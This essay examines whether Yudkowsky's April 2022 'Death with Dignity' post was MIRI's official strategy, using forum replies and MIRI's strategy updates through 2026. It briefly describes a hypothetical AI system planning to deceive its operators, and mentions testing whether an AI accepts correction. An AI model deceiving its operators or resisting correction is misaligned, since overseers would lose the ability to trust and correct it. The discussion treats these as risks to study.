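# Was "Death with Dignity" MIRI's official strategy or Eliezer Yudkowsky's personal framing?

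## The April 2022 post and what it says

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Almost all the evidence suggests that the title was a joke and that he was describing his personal outlook on working under a grim forecast, and a frame of mind he found motivating, rather than a strategy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had adopted. MIRI's leaders did share much of his pessimism, though, and the organisation later repeated some of his advice without the slogan.

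MIRI is a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that works on the danger from smarter-than-human AI. Its main research subject was alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. In 2022 Yudkowsky was a senior researcher there and its best-known voice, but Nate Soares ran it as executive director. The post appeared on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. MIRI also published institutional material there, so the venue doesn't show whether the post expressed MIRI's view or Yudkowsky's own.

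An official strategy here means a course of action that an organisation's leaders adopt and state in its name, and that directs its staff and money. MIRI does publish such strategies. In its April 2024 newsletter, for example, MIRI (2024) announced that "our new top priority is broad public communication and policy change", and a change in leadership came with the new direction. The title of the 2022 post is worded like such an announcement, saying that MIRI has a new strategy, but the text of the post is not one.

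### From the summary to the proposal

In his opening summary, Yudkowsky writes that humanity will not solve the alignment problem or even put up much of a fight, so "we should shift the focus of our efforts" to helping it die with slightly more dignity. He says of his own organisation that "MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do). He gives the schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, no chance of working before the AI company DeepMind destroys the world. He also imagines a best case for Chris Olah, who tries to read what is going on inside neural networks. In it, someone at DeepMind uses Olah's methods to warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what to do and nobody knows, so they carry on because the evidence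 is uncertain and rival projects are close behind.

Yudkowsky says it is hard to stay motivated with prospects that bad, since doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He offers his remedy in the first person: "I would suggest reframing the problem - especially on an emotional level". He wants people to stop setting their hearts on survival and try to make the defeat a little less disgraceful. On this view, Olah's work counts as dignified even if it fails, because a species whose engineers overrode a warning has done better than one in which nobody tried to build an alarm.

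Behind the gallows humour is a practical argument, which Yudkowsky calls the "real subtext". He might be wrong about the situation in a way that makes alignment easier. If so, only people who have prepared seriously will be able to take advantage of it, and the work that earns dignity would also prepare them. He immediately warns readers not to rely on this possibility. When someone is fundamentally wrong about rocketry, he points out, the rocket usually explodes earlier rather than landing on target with half the fuel.

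### What the numbered questions rule out

In ordinary English, "death with dignity" belongs to the debate over assisted dying, where it means accepting death on one's own terms, so a reader could easily take it as advice to stop fighting. Yudkowsky rejects that reading in the first of the six numbered questions that take up the rest of the post. Asked by an imagined reader whether dignity means accepting certain death and no longer fighting, he answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve anyone's chances. He adds that fighting a little longer earns a little more dignity.

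He spends more effort answering the tempting argument that if the objections to a scheme are right, everyone dies anyway, so its proponent may as well assume they are wrong. Part of his reply is that people never do this only once. They assume away the next unpleasant fact too, and gradually end up planning for a world that hardly resembles the real one. (Three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all being true.) He also thinks first impressions of schemes in this field are far too optimistic. A scheme that looks certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance, and one that looks 40% likely to work has none. Desperate schemes also take resources from people who are working on the problem as it is.

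Public panic fails his test because it associates a true belief with people who cannot control themselves. Lying to keep everyone calm has a deeper problem, which is that if good people lie, others can no longer rely on what they say, and when a real chance appears, the people they deceived have no reason to coordinate with them. When the imagined reader keeps trying to justify the lie by calculation, Yudkowsky tells him to leave expected-utility reasoning alone. He says some people, when asked why they should not rob a bank and give the money to the poor, think unprompted of insurance costs, damaged reputations and a society where nobody trusts anyone. Those people can safely reason about consequences. Others consider only the benefit to the poor, and he wants them to rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

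Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to extreme and unethical plans. He argues that no such plan would save the world, so breaking one's principles would gain nothing: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." When the reader objects that some of his fans seem less safe to be around, he concedes that he failed to teach them what he knows. All of this is guidance on how a person should think and behave, and it does not cover what MIRI's researchers should work on.

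### Dignity as a unit

Yudkowsky, half in jest, defines dignity mathematically, measuring it in humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of survival moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, which almost exactly doubles them, a gain of about one bit. Both chances round to zero, hence the joke about doubling from 0% to 0%. Going from 50% to 67% moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, which is also a gain of one bit, although the probability rises about 170 times as much. Yudkowsky has in mind an S-shaped curve of success against effort. Near the bottom of the curve, a lot of work barely changes the probability, which is discouraging. On a log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, so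 equal progress shows up as an equal gain at any point.

Measuring progress in log odds appealed even to a commenter who disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 99%, and a research breakthrough lowers their estimates to 10% and 98%. In percentages they seem to disagree widely about how much it helped, but in log odds it is worth 1.17 bits to the first and 1.01 to the second. Another commenter compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning one digit is worth 3.32 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten, so two people can agree on the progress while disagreeing about how much is left.

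Log odds has a flaw as a goal in its own right, though, which a commenter quickly found. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. But if you average the log odds of the two outcomes, the gamble scores the same as a guaranteed chance of about 0.32%, which is worse. The ranking therefore depends on whether the scoring happens before or after the gamble resolves, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard axioms of rational choice under risk. Someone who maximised expected log odds might even avoid learning facts about humanity's prospects, because the news would spread the estimates out and lower the average score.

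The reply in the thread distinguished short-term from long-term play. A gambler with many bets ahead should refuse a 51% chance of doubling the whole bankroll against a 49% chance of losing it, even though the bet is favourable on average, because losing everything would end the betting. Accumulating small proportional gains is the better policy as long as more chances to make them keep coming and no chance of one big jump is in sight. On this account, "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities", and dignity is the day-to-day goal while survival still looks very unlikely. But a person who really expects to keep gaining should already be more hopeful today, which is a problem for log odds as a theory of what to want, and much less of one for log odds as a rule of thumb. The reply presented the benefit as what a person gains when they "deliberately assume an emotional stance", which is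 very different from a rule for dividing up a research budget.

Yudkowsky also awards dignity points to individuals, writing that anyone who helps humanity die with one more point dies with a hundred of their own.

### Who is speaking

Most of the confusion comes from the word "we". In the summary line, Yudkowsky writes that "we" should shift "our efforts", and because the title begins with MIRI, a reader could reasonably take "we" to mean the organisation. But the sentence before it is about humanity, and the proposal that follows is addressed to anyone who works on the problem. "We" clearly means MIRI in one short passage, where Yudkowsky asks whether people there are sad that Earth seems likely to fail (yes) and whether they are sad that they tried (no). He says that somebody had to make a serious attempt in case that was all it took, and that the alternative was to pick easy problems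 and make "an illusion of progress".

Yudkowsky names MIRI three times in the body of the post, always before the numbered questions, and each time he is judging past work. His admission that this work had not solved alignment has institutional weight, but it was not new. Soares had written in December 2020 that MIRI's main research push had largely failed.

Everything forward-looking in the post is in the first person singular. Yudkowsky uses "I" when he suggests the reframing, and again when he says that he fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, burned out to some degree, and is now taking time partly off. His time off is the only change in anyone's working arrangements that the post contains. He names no programme that MIRI will start or close, no budget and no change of staff, and he does not mention Soares. Outside the title he uses the noun "strategy" once, for the mistake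 of acting as though a doomed scheme will work. Near the end, when he explains why he no longer worries about causing panic, he writes that "There are no plans left to avoid disrupting", which would be an odd thing to write when announcing a plan.

### The April Fool's question

Given its date, the whole post could be read as a joke, and Yudkowsky addresses this in the sixth question: "All of this is just an April Fool's joke, right?" He answers "Why, of course!" and adds that it is "a preview of what might be needful to say later", if matters become that desperate. When the reader says that would be a relief, he replies that "Only you can decide" which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to work out what is true.

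Just before this exchange, Yudkowsky argues for speaking plainly even though some people may respond badly, and says he wants to leave those people "an easy line of retreat". His evasive answer to the sixth question provides one. Readers who need the post to be a joke can accept his "of course" and leave, and he wishes them well, expecting them to be happier and less disruptive that way. The answer also doesn't deny the irony to readers who notice it. He would have written the same answer whether or not he meant the rest of the post, so it isn't evidence either way. His MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger had to separate the joking parts from the serious ones in a comment.

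Even a direct answer would not have settled whether "Death with Dignity" was MIRI's official strategy. It would have told readers only whether Yudkowsky was sincere, and he could be sincere without speaking for MIRI.

### An older phrase

Yudkowsky's earlier conversations are better evidence that he was sincere, because he had been talking about dying with dignity for months without framing it as a joke. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* compiles passages from six conversations that MIRI published between November 2021 and March 2022.

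The closest precursor to the post is *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation from early September 2021 that MIRI published that November. An anonymous participant asked how Yudkowsky would reallocate researchers if he were their dictator. He began with "I don't know", called the situation incredibly grim, and said the best hope was a "miracle", by which he meant some respect in which his picture of the world was wrong in a helpful direction. He said that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looks like "Trying to die with more dignity ...", where the mainline is the course of events he thought most likely. The post made the same central argument seven months later. The exchange is also the best evidence for reading the phrase as strategy, because he was answering a question about directing researchers. But his concrete suggestions in that discussion were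 separate and much more ordinary, such as building the capacity to run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them, and finding exceptional people with new ideas.

Elsewhere in the series, Yudkowsky uses dignity as a measure of how competently people behave while things go wrong. In a September 2021 conversation with Soares and the investor Jaan Tallinn, he ranked ways of failing to check whether an AI system accepts correction. He considered it undignified for developers to train the system on cases they should have kept back as a test. He thought it worse to see bad behaviour in the test and proceed anyway, and worse still to have no test because nobody thought of one. In the last of the conversations, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), he distinguished a scenario where "we die with an unrealistic amount of dignity" from a realistic one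 where everybody dies much faster. MIRI put that conversation online on 2 March, thirty days before the April post.

On its index page for the series, MIRI summarised the September discussion as an update on "Eliezer's current epistemic state", meaning what he then believed and how firmly. On the same page, it recommended Soares's comments on a report about power-seeking AI as a good distillation of "MIRI leadership's qualitative views".

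## What MIRI staff said the title meant

The post drew more than 500 comments, and one commenter asked whether it was official. The commenter complained that the title announced a new strategy, but Yudkowsky had written almost nothing about what MIRI would do differently. The commenter also suspected that publishing on 1 April gave him plausible deniability for extreme and poorly supported claims. Four people with formal ties to MIRI, including a board director, had already joined the discussion without clearing this up. MIRI relied on communities of supporters who needed to know what it was really doing, so the commenter wanted its leaders, naming Soares and Malo Bourgon, to explain how Yudkowsky's writing over the past year related to MIRI's research and strategy. The commenter wanted this explanation to be independent of Yudkowsky's own recent output.

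Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's communications, replied in a comment that April. He said he had shown it to Yudkowsky and Soares and that both had endorsed it. This makes it the closest thing to an official statement of what the title meant, although it was less independent of Yudkowsky than the commenter had hoped.

### Two jokes in a sincere post

Bensinger said the post's title and its answer to the sixth question were jokes. As far as he knew, the rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion, with no more hyperbole than usual. That included Yudkowsky's suggestion that others who shared his pessimism adopt his attitude, partly to avoid fooling themselves.

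Bensinger said the title was funny because it didn't make sense. He said that neither believing catastrophe is likely nor adopting a particular mental framing is a strategy, and that he was even more confused by the idea that it could be MIRI's "policy".

Bensinger's account contradicts the literal wording of the answer to the sixth question. He quoted its description of the post as a preview of what might need saying later, and said the description was untrue. In his view, Yudkowsky was half-pretending in that answer that everything before it was a joke, so the answer is not a reliable guide to the rest of the post. He also read "0%" less literally, but only because Yudkowsky writes colloquially everywhere.

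Another commenter objected that if Yudkowsky really believed things were this desperate, the answer to the sixth question was a lie unless he clarified it. Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive, and that it isn't lying to call yourself a teapot when everyone knows you are not one. The commenter asked what everyone was supposed to know here, and another reader was unsure whether the post was a joke. Yudkowsky's defence depends on readers recognising the joke, and some had not. The title has the same problem, because it works as a joke only for people who already know that MIRI would not announce such a thing.

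Anna Salamon, the board director among the earlier commenters, had also joked about the title. She thought a headline in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion* would in some ways be more accurate: "Eliezer announces on MIRI's behalf that 'MIRI adopts new "Death With Dignity" strategy.'" The joke was that one man was announcing a position for a whole organisation, and she expected the views of people working there to vary considerably. But she also said that she loved the post and that Yudkowsky had always been pivotal in MIRI.

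### Five possible meanings

Bensinger then listed five things that "MIRI's new strategy is 'Death with Dignity'" might mean and gave a verdict on each. He accepted only one, that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership thought humanity's chance of success was very low and would "(continue to) make org decisions accordingly". He weighted people by their say in the organisation's decisions, and a plurality need not be a majority. In another discussion later in 2022, he said that the leadership group was not just Yudkowsky and Soares, but it gave their views a lot of weight.

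The pessimism did affect MIRI's work, so people who took the title seriously had good grounds for doing so. Bensinger said in the later discussion that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares was then focusing on his own alignment research. They thought MIRI's projects were progressing too slowly given how soon they expected AGI, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to become its focus. Some researchers were still working on the older programmes.

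But the word "continue" implies that the strategy did not change. Bensinger pointed out that Soares had already been very pessimistic in 2014, before he became executive director, when the *Financial Times* reported him as giving a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him, as did how well some important people understood the problem. He later decided that they understood it less well than he had thought, and the political situation also got worse. Individual researchers chose their own directions and did not need approval from Soares or Yudkowsky.

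Bensinger wasn't sure why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did, but he guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had become gloomier and less certain about which concrete actions would help, and so put more hope in candid conversation across the wider community. MIRI published more of its thinking that year, and Bensinger gave the same reason for it. If the post was part of any organisational shift, it was this move towards speaking openly, not the adoption of dignity as a goal.

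The second possible meaning was that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below about 5%. Bensinger called this false and cited a survey he ran in May 2021, published as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including 17 at MIRI, and 44 people replied. In the second question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The five respondents who identified as MIRI staff answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The median across all respondents was 30%.

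Subtracting the MIRI answers from 100% leaves 34%, 30%, 30%, 4% and 2%, so only two of the five would fall below the 5% line. These remainders may be higher than the respondents' estimated chances of success, since a respondent could also expect the future to go badly for other reasons. The respondent who answered 96% said the figure might be closer to 85% if the question had excluded disasters that developers had not cared about preventing.

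Five volunteers can't show how opinion at MIRI was distributed, and Bensinger warned that the full team might be much more or much less pessimistic. Their answers are better evidence against a claim about everyone at MIRI, because a single exception would refute it. For that claim to be true in April 2022, all three of the less pessimistic respondents would have had to become drastically more pessimistic in eleven months, or have expected failure mostly from other causes. Bensinger didn't think the range of views had changed much. The answers suggest that the MIRI staff who replied were much more pessimistic than the rest of the field but disagreed about whether the situation was bad or nearly hopeless.

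Bensinger also rejected the idea that MIRI would require present or future researchers to think in terms of death with dignity. He said MIRI did not dictate anyone's p(doom) (their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe) or how people motivated themselves. This matters most for the question of official status, because an organisation could adopt an outlook as well as a research plan. The commenter who had asked for clarification said afterwards that they had understood the title in roughly this way, as an organisational philosophy with the exaggeration removed.

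Bensinger's other comments in the thread support this. One popular reply rejected Yudkowsky's framing as "tantamount to giving up", and Bensinger said he loved both that reply and the post. He recommended that people try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, and said he would not recommend Yudkowsky's to everyone doing this kind of work. When someone suggested that MIRI's staff were now aiming to die with more dignity instead of trying to win, he answered, "I think of myself as working to win the future". It would be very strange for MIRI's communications lead to openly use a different framing from the title's if the organisation had just adopted the title's framing.

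Bensinger answered "False, obviously" to the suggestion that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk. MIRI staff were still arguing against the idea in 2023. One of them wrote that people could believe it only by taking the title at face value or forgetting that "other people work at MIRI who are not Eliezer". Three full-time staff were still working on a surviving branch of MIRI's 2017 research programme, and MIRI was still funding Scott Garrabrant's mathematical work on the foundations of agency. Yudkowsky and Soares would have said in 2020 that they spent time every working day on a technical research programme of their own, but would not have said so in 2023. Staff described this change as not knowing what to do, and said MIRI would eagerly pursue a good idea if someone had one.

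The last possible meaning was that MIRI was making pessimism part of its identity and would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved. Bensinger again answered "False, obviously". He gave no separate argument, but his earlier account of Soares's views supports his answer, since Soares had become more hopeful when he thought the evidence justified it.

### An overdue strategy post

The commenter thanked Bensinger and said the reply had helped, but thought people could hardly be blamed for being confused by a post that joked about which of its parts were jokes. The commenter also thought MIRI could have saved itself a lot of trouble by publishing some of Bensinger's explanations months earlier, including those about the leadership's low estimate of the chance of success and the researchers' freedom to choose their own work. Bensinger believed MIRI had said similar things in public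 several times, but agreed that "we're overdue for a MIRI strategy post" collecting the main points in one place.

He would have had little reason to say this if MIRI had just published its strategy under Yudkowsky's name. The commenter similarly concluded that MIRI's change of direction was still in flux, or at least not ready to be explained, and looked forward to a proper update. MIRI did not publish its next strategy update until January 2024.

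The commenter also said that some readers felt "hung out to dry" because Yudkowsky seemed to think nearly every approach to alignment would fail and hadn't told them what to do instead. Bensinger pointed to Yudkowsky's remarks from September 2021 about preparing for a miracle, then gave his own recommendations. He wanted people to help the machine-learning field understand the situation and to work on resolving the major disagreements about AI risk. He also wanted new approaches to alignment, especially ways of making AI systems easier to understand, and teams that could run first-rate experiments if a promising idea turned up. This list looks much more like a strategy than anything in the April post, but Bensinger offered it as his own opinion and noted that Yudkowsky might disagree with him about where good surprises were most likely to come from.

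### How far the reply settles the matter

Bensinger's reply is authoritative mainly because Soares endorsed it. Yudkowsky could say what he had meant, but Soares ran MIRI and was in a position to know whether it had a new strategy. The evidence for the endorsement is Bensinger's word, but he gave it publicly in a thread where Yudkowsky was answering comments, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. MIRI had an interest in calming people down, but Bensinger also confirmed that its leaders were very pessimistic and acted on that pessimism, which was not reassuring.

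He also hedged his claims about Yudkowsky's intentions. He introduced his account of the post as "my model", and used "AFAIK" (as far as I know) when he identified the jokes. He was much firmer about what MIRI required of its staff and whether it had given up, which he could know directly.

However, the reply was a poor way to correct the record. It was one comment among hundreds, under a post whose title still said that MIRI had announced a strategy. Many people who saw the title will never have seen the reply, and the commenter who prompted it thought that many of those alarmed by Yudkowsky's statements had not read them in full. A newsletter later used Bensinger's comment to correct its description of the post, but a short statement from Soares at the top of the post would have reached far more people.

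### "Dignity" in Soares's writing

Soares also used the vocabulary, which makes it harder to treat the framing as Yudkowsky's alone. In a July 2022 write-up for MIRI about the hard parts of alignment, he said there was "dignity in attacking a variety of other real problems". He also said one proposal was as dignified as other attempts to get around the central difficulty, and that it would be undignified for the world to die of antitrust law.

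A reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the April post had given them, and they thought many others, "pretty bad mental health issues for a few months". They would rather aim at not dying than at dying with dignity, because dignity would be the wrong goal wherever the two goals differed. They had now seen the word "dignity" in several serious MIRI writings and worried that it would become a standard part of MIRI's messaging.

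Another participant doubted that Soares's wording had anything to do with the April post. Bensinger assumed that it did, and agreed that the post "shouldn't have been framed as an April Fool's thing". He supposed Yudkowsky had not expected the post to have such an impact, partly because Yudkowsky had already said much the same thing in the widely read discussion of November 2021. That would explain why Yudkowsky was careless with the title, even though many readers first encountered the idea in the post, as an announcement from MIRI.

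Soares's choice of words shows that MIRI's leadership made some use of the framing, but not that he directed the organisation by it. The objecting reader noticed that Soares mostly used the word to praise other people's research that would fail if MIRI's usual view of the problem was right, but was worth doing in case that view was wrong. Yudkowsky used the word for a similar kind of work.

Bensinger apologised for the distress and said he didn't know whether complaints like this one would persuade Soares or Yudkowsky to drop the word. He suggested that if they kept it, someone should explain how to make a web browser replace "dignity" with something sillier. He thought the framing was good for some people but was confident that many others should not use it regularly when thinking.

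## MIRI's formal strategy statements from 2020 to 2026

When Bensinger agreed in 2022 that MIRI owed its supporters a strategy post, the latest one was *2020 Updates and Strategy*, from December 2020, by Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer. Bourgon reported that MIRI would spend slightly over $7.4 million that year and forecast spending between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. He also explained which research MIRI was scaling back and what the people working on it would do instead. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post included no such information.

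MIRI had begun the research in 2017, looking for a new basis for building AI that would make systems easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train neural networks. Soares wrote in the update that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The slow pace was part of the trouble, and he thought it made sense to switch to a project that might still influence the first AGI systems. MIRI's research leaders were also pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from other groups.

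Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI said in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it was "looking for new angles of attack", but it had not chosen one. Bourgon said MIRI might host a variety of research approaches, for example, or commit to a single new one if a good enough candidate turned up. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because he wanted to wait until its plans were more solid, and he promised more news about "our new strategy" then.

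That promise helps explain why people took the April 2022 title seriously. MIRI kept most of its research private by default. Its supporters had been waiting more than fifteen months to hear what it would do next, and the title seemed to announce it.

### What MIRI did in 2021 and 2022

MIRI's next strategy update, the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, came out in January 2024. Bourgon wrote this one too, by then as chief executive, and Soares had become president. The update calls the December 2020 document "our last strategy update", so Bourgon did not count the April 2022 post as one. This is better evidence than Bensinger's comment in one respect, because Bourgon was recounting MIRI's recent history rather than answering people whom the post had alarmed.

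By Bourgon's account, MIRI's leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans. MIRI also supported the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, along with Agent Foundations, its mathematical research on agency. Staff talked with other people working on the danger from AI and wrote up many of their background views. The "Death with Dignity" post could be one of those write-ups, but Bourgon describes nothing like a decision to pursue dignity.

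MIRI gives a similar history in a timeline on its website, where it writes that its leaders began "a major pivot to chasing what scraps of hope remained" in 2020. The wording sounds a lot like the "Death with Dignity" post, but the pivot began more than a year before the post. For 2021 and 2022, the timeline lists only the write-ups and the dialogues with other researchers.

MIRI promoted other pieces from 2022 more prominently than the April post. Its July newsletter (MIRI, 2022) led with "three major new posts", starting with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, in which Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect a catastrophe. MIRI (2022) also published a collection of 23 of the year's write-ups and conversations that omits the April post. The collection is about alignment, so the omission may only reflect the post's subject, but the collection also includes a piece on how slowly good conversations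 about AGI spread among machine-learning researchers.

The strategy category on MIRI's blog has no entries between Yudkowsky's September 2021 discussion and Bourgon's account of a US Senate forum in December 2023, so it doesn't include "Death with Dignity," from April 2022. The absence doesn't prove much, since Yudkowsky published the post on LessWrong. The category also contains some evidence that the idea was official strategy, because in the September 2021 discussion Yudkowsky talked about trying to die with more dignity. But MIRI uses the label loosely, and the same category includes an essay that opens with the author's previous career as a high-school English teacher.

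### The 2024 decision

Bourgon wrote that MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023. Its main aim was now to get the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. Communications would support that aim by explaining MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience. MIRI would continue its research, including some on alignment, but would probably give it a lower priority than policy and communications.

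To describe the kind of agreement he had in mind, Bourgon cited Yudkowsky's March 2023 *TIME* article, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with real enforcement. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI thought the next best aim was an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field.

MIRI had long considered such an agreement so difficult that it put much more hope in a technical solution. Bourgon said this changed because MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because its efforts to communicate had gone moderately well.

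The first of these was partly due to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. They were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

The public's reaction was more encouraging. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, and his *TIME* article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Many people with no background in the subject responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global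 priority. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened the Senate forum by asking participants for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of looked even less likely to succeed.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the choice in a footnote to the update. She accepted that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was its real advantage in the longer run and that it should hire more people for empirical work. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies instead of philosophical arguments for the public. Over the next one to three years, she expected influencing those companies and building agreement among researchers to achieve more than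 substantial new regulation.

In another footnote, Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, so that smarter successors could work on the problem. MIRI continued to fund alignment research anyway. This shows that MIRI could include an opinion attributed to Yudkowsky about what the field should do, even in its formal strategy, without following it.

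Some readers of the update also objected to the new direction. One argued that the lack of success so far was weak evidence that alignment was hopeless, because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared this to physics, where researchers spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein made sudden progress by dropping the idea of absolute rest. Much of MIRI's case does depend on whether alignment can be solved in time. Someone replying for MIRI in the same discussion was comfortable assuming that nobody would do so, but said that without that assumption they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

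### How the update compares with the post

In the update, Bourgon listed the main points that MIRI had tried to communicate in its 2021 and 2022 write-ups, and one of them is close to Yudkowsky's advice in the post. Bourgon wrote that it would be a mistake to give up, but also a mistake to pile up optimistic assumptions and start "mentally living in a more-optimistic (but not real) world". He argued that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, and that people who had kept in touch with reality would be better placed to use it. Yudkowsky had called this same practical argument the "real subtext" of the post. Both men thought the outlook was dire and favoured candour. Bourgon described honesty as a good default that would also bring important ideas into public discussion.

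MIRI stated much of the post's advice in its own name, but Bourgon included it in a summary of what MIRI believed and gave the organisation's objectives separately. He did not ask anyone to stop setting their heart on survival or to measure their work in log odds.

To illustrate how bad MIRI thought the situation was, Bourgon quoted Yudkowsky's remarks from late 2021 about hoping for a miracle. His quotation ends with "we can try to prepare for that unknown miracle". The original sentence, which *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* reproduces, continues after a semicolon with the remark about trying to die with more dignity. Bourgon did not explain why he stopped at the semicolon.

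The biggest disagreement is about politics. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was not primarily social or political. By January 2024 MIRI had placed most of its remaining hope in governments, and Bourgon thought the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier because the public conversation had changed. He said MIRI would expand its communications and research teams and work with outside groups that were freer to do political advocacy, since MIRI's status as a charity limited what it could do itself.

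### Whether MIRI later carried out the post's "strategy"

The 2024 shift could be read as the death-with-dignity strategy put into practice. MIRI gave up most of its hope in technical work, which was the premise of the post, and started telling the public plainly how bad things were. Yudkowsky played a large part in this. Harlan Stewart, who took over MIRI's newsletter in 2024, wrote that Yudkowsky's "very candid" *TIME* article had begun MIRI's new wave of public outreach. The dates are also close, since MIRI (2025) said in a fundraising appeal that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022, the year of the post.

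But MIRI's explanation depends heavily on events after the post. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and the public response that changed MIRI's mind about governments also came in 2023. If that response had been hostile or indifferent, MIRI would have had only one of its two reasons for the shift. Yudkowsky had worried in the post about public panic, but in 2023 MIRI found that ordinary people could hear the argument without panicking, which it could not have known when he wrote.

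A more basic problem with the claim is that Yudkowsky's definition counts any plan that improves humanity's odds of survival as dignified, so it gives no reason to prefer a treaty campaign to research. Doubling MIRI's mathematics team in 2024 would also have qualified if the work had helped. More plausibly, the leaders' pessimism led to both the post and the later shift, and the events of 2023 determined which direction MIRI took.

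### MIRI's priorities from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, explained how it would pursue the new aim. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* gave the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide "before it is too late". Duleba mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach the people who advise them, and the general public, because elected politicians respond to voters' demands.

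Several people had told Duleba to be more diplomatic, but she decided against it. She wrote that other organisations were already taking the moderate approach and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. She thought audiences could tell when someone was managing them, and that no diluted message would persuade a government to do something so drastic. Her argument for candour is much more political than the one in the post, where Yudkowsky was concerned with trust between people working on the problem.

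Duleba also wrote that MIRI was not trying to increase Yudkowsky's influence or fame, and was doing "quite the opposite". He had limited time and energy, and she hoped to find another spokesperson so that the public would not see MIRI only through him.

MIRI has kept the same priorities since. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. That December, a member of its communications team told an Effective Altruism Forum user that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". In 2025 much of MIRI's outreach centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September, so Yudkowsky remained one of MIRI's most visible representatives despite Duleba's hopes. That year MIRI also held its first fundraiser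 in six years, with a target of $6 million.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, set up in 2024, worked out what a halt would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use existing, safe AI applications.

By 2026 the objective was the same but the outreach was broader. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), dated the organisation's "strategy pivot" to 2024 and described its work since then as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt. MIRI had started a daily news service that also covered subjects such as jobs and privacy, hoping that readers who came for those would become more open to its view of the long-term danger. In 2024 Duleba had ruled out investing in protests,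 but the newsletter included details of a march in San Francisco. Its list of recent media appearances featured Soares and Bourgon, but not Yudkowsky.

MIRI now says on its website that stopping AI development until someone has solved alignment is "the only reasonable response". In the newest newsletter on its blog as of November 2026, MIRI opened by announcing that the global conversation on AI had begun, and cited calls for a possible slowdown from company heads and more than a thousand employees. Shortly before that, MIRI gave away a thousand electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

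### Who speaks for MIRI

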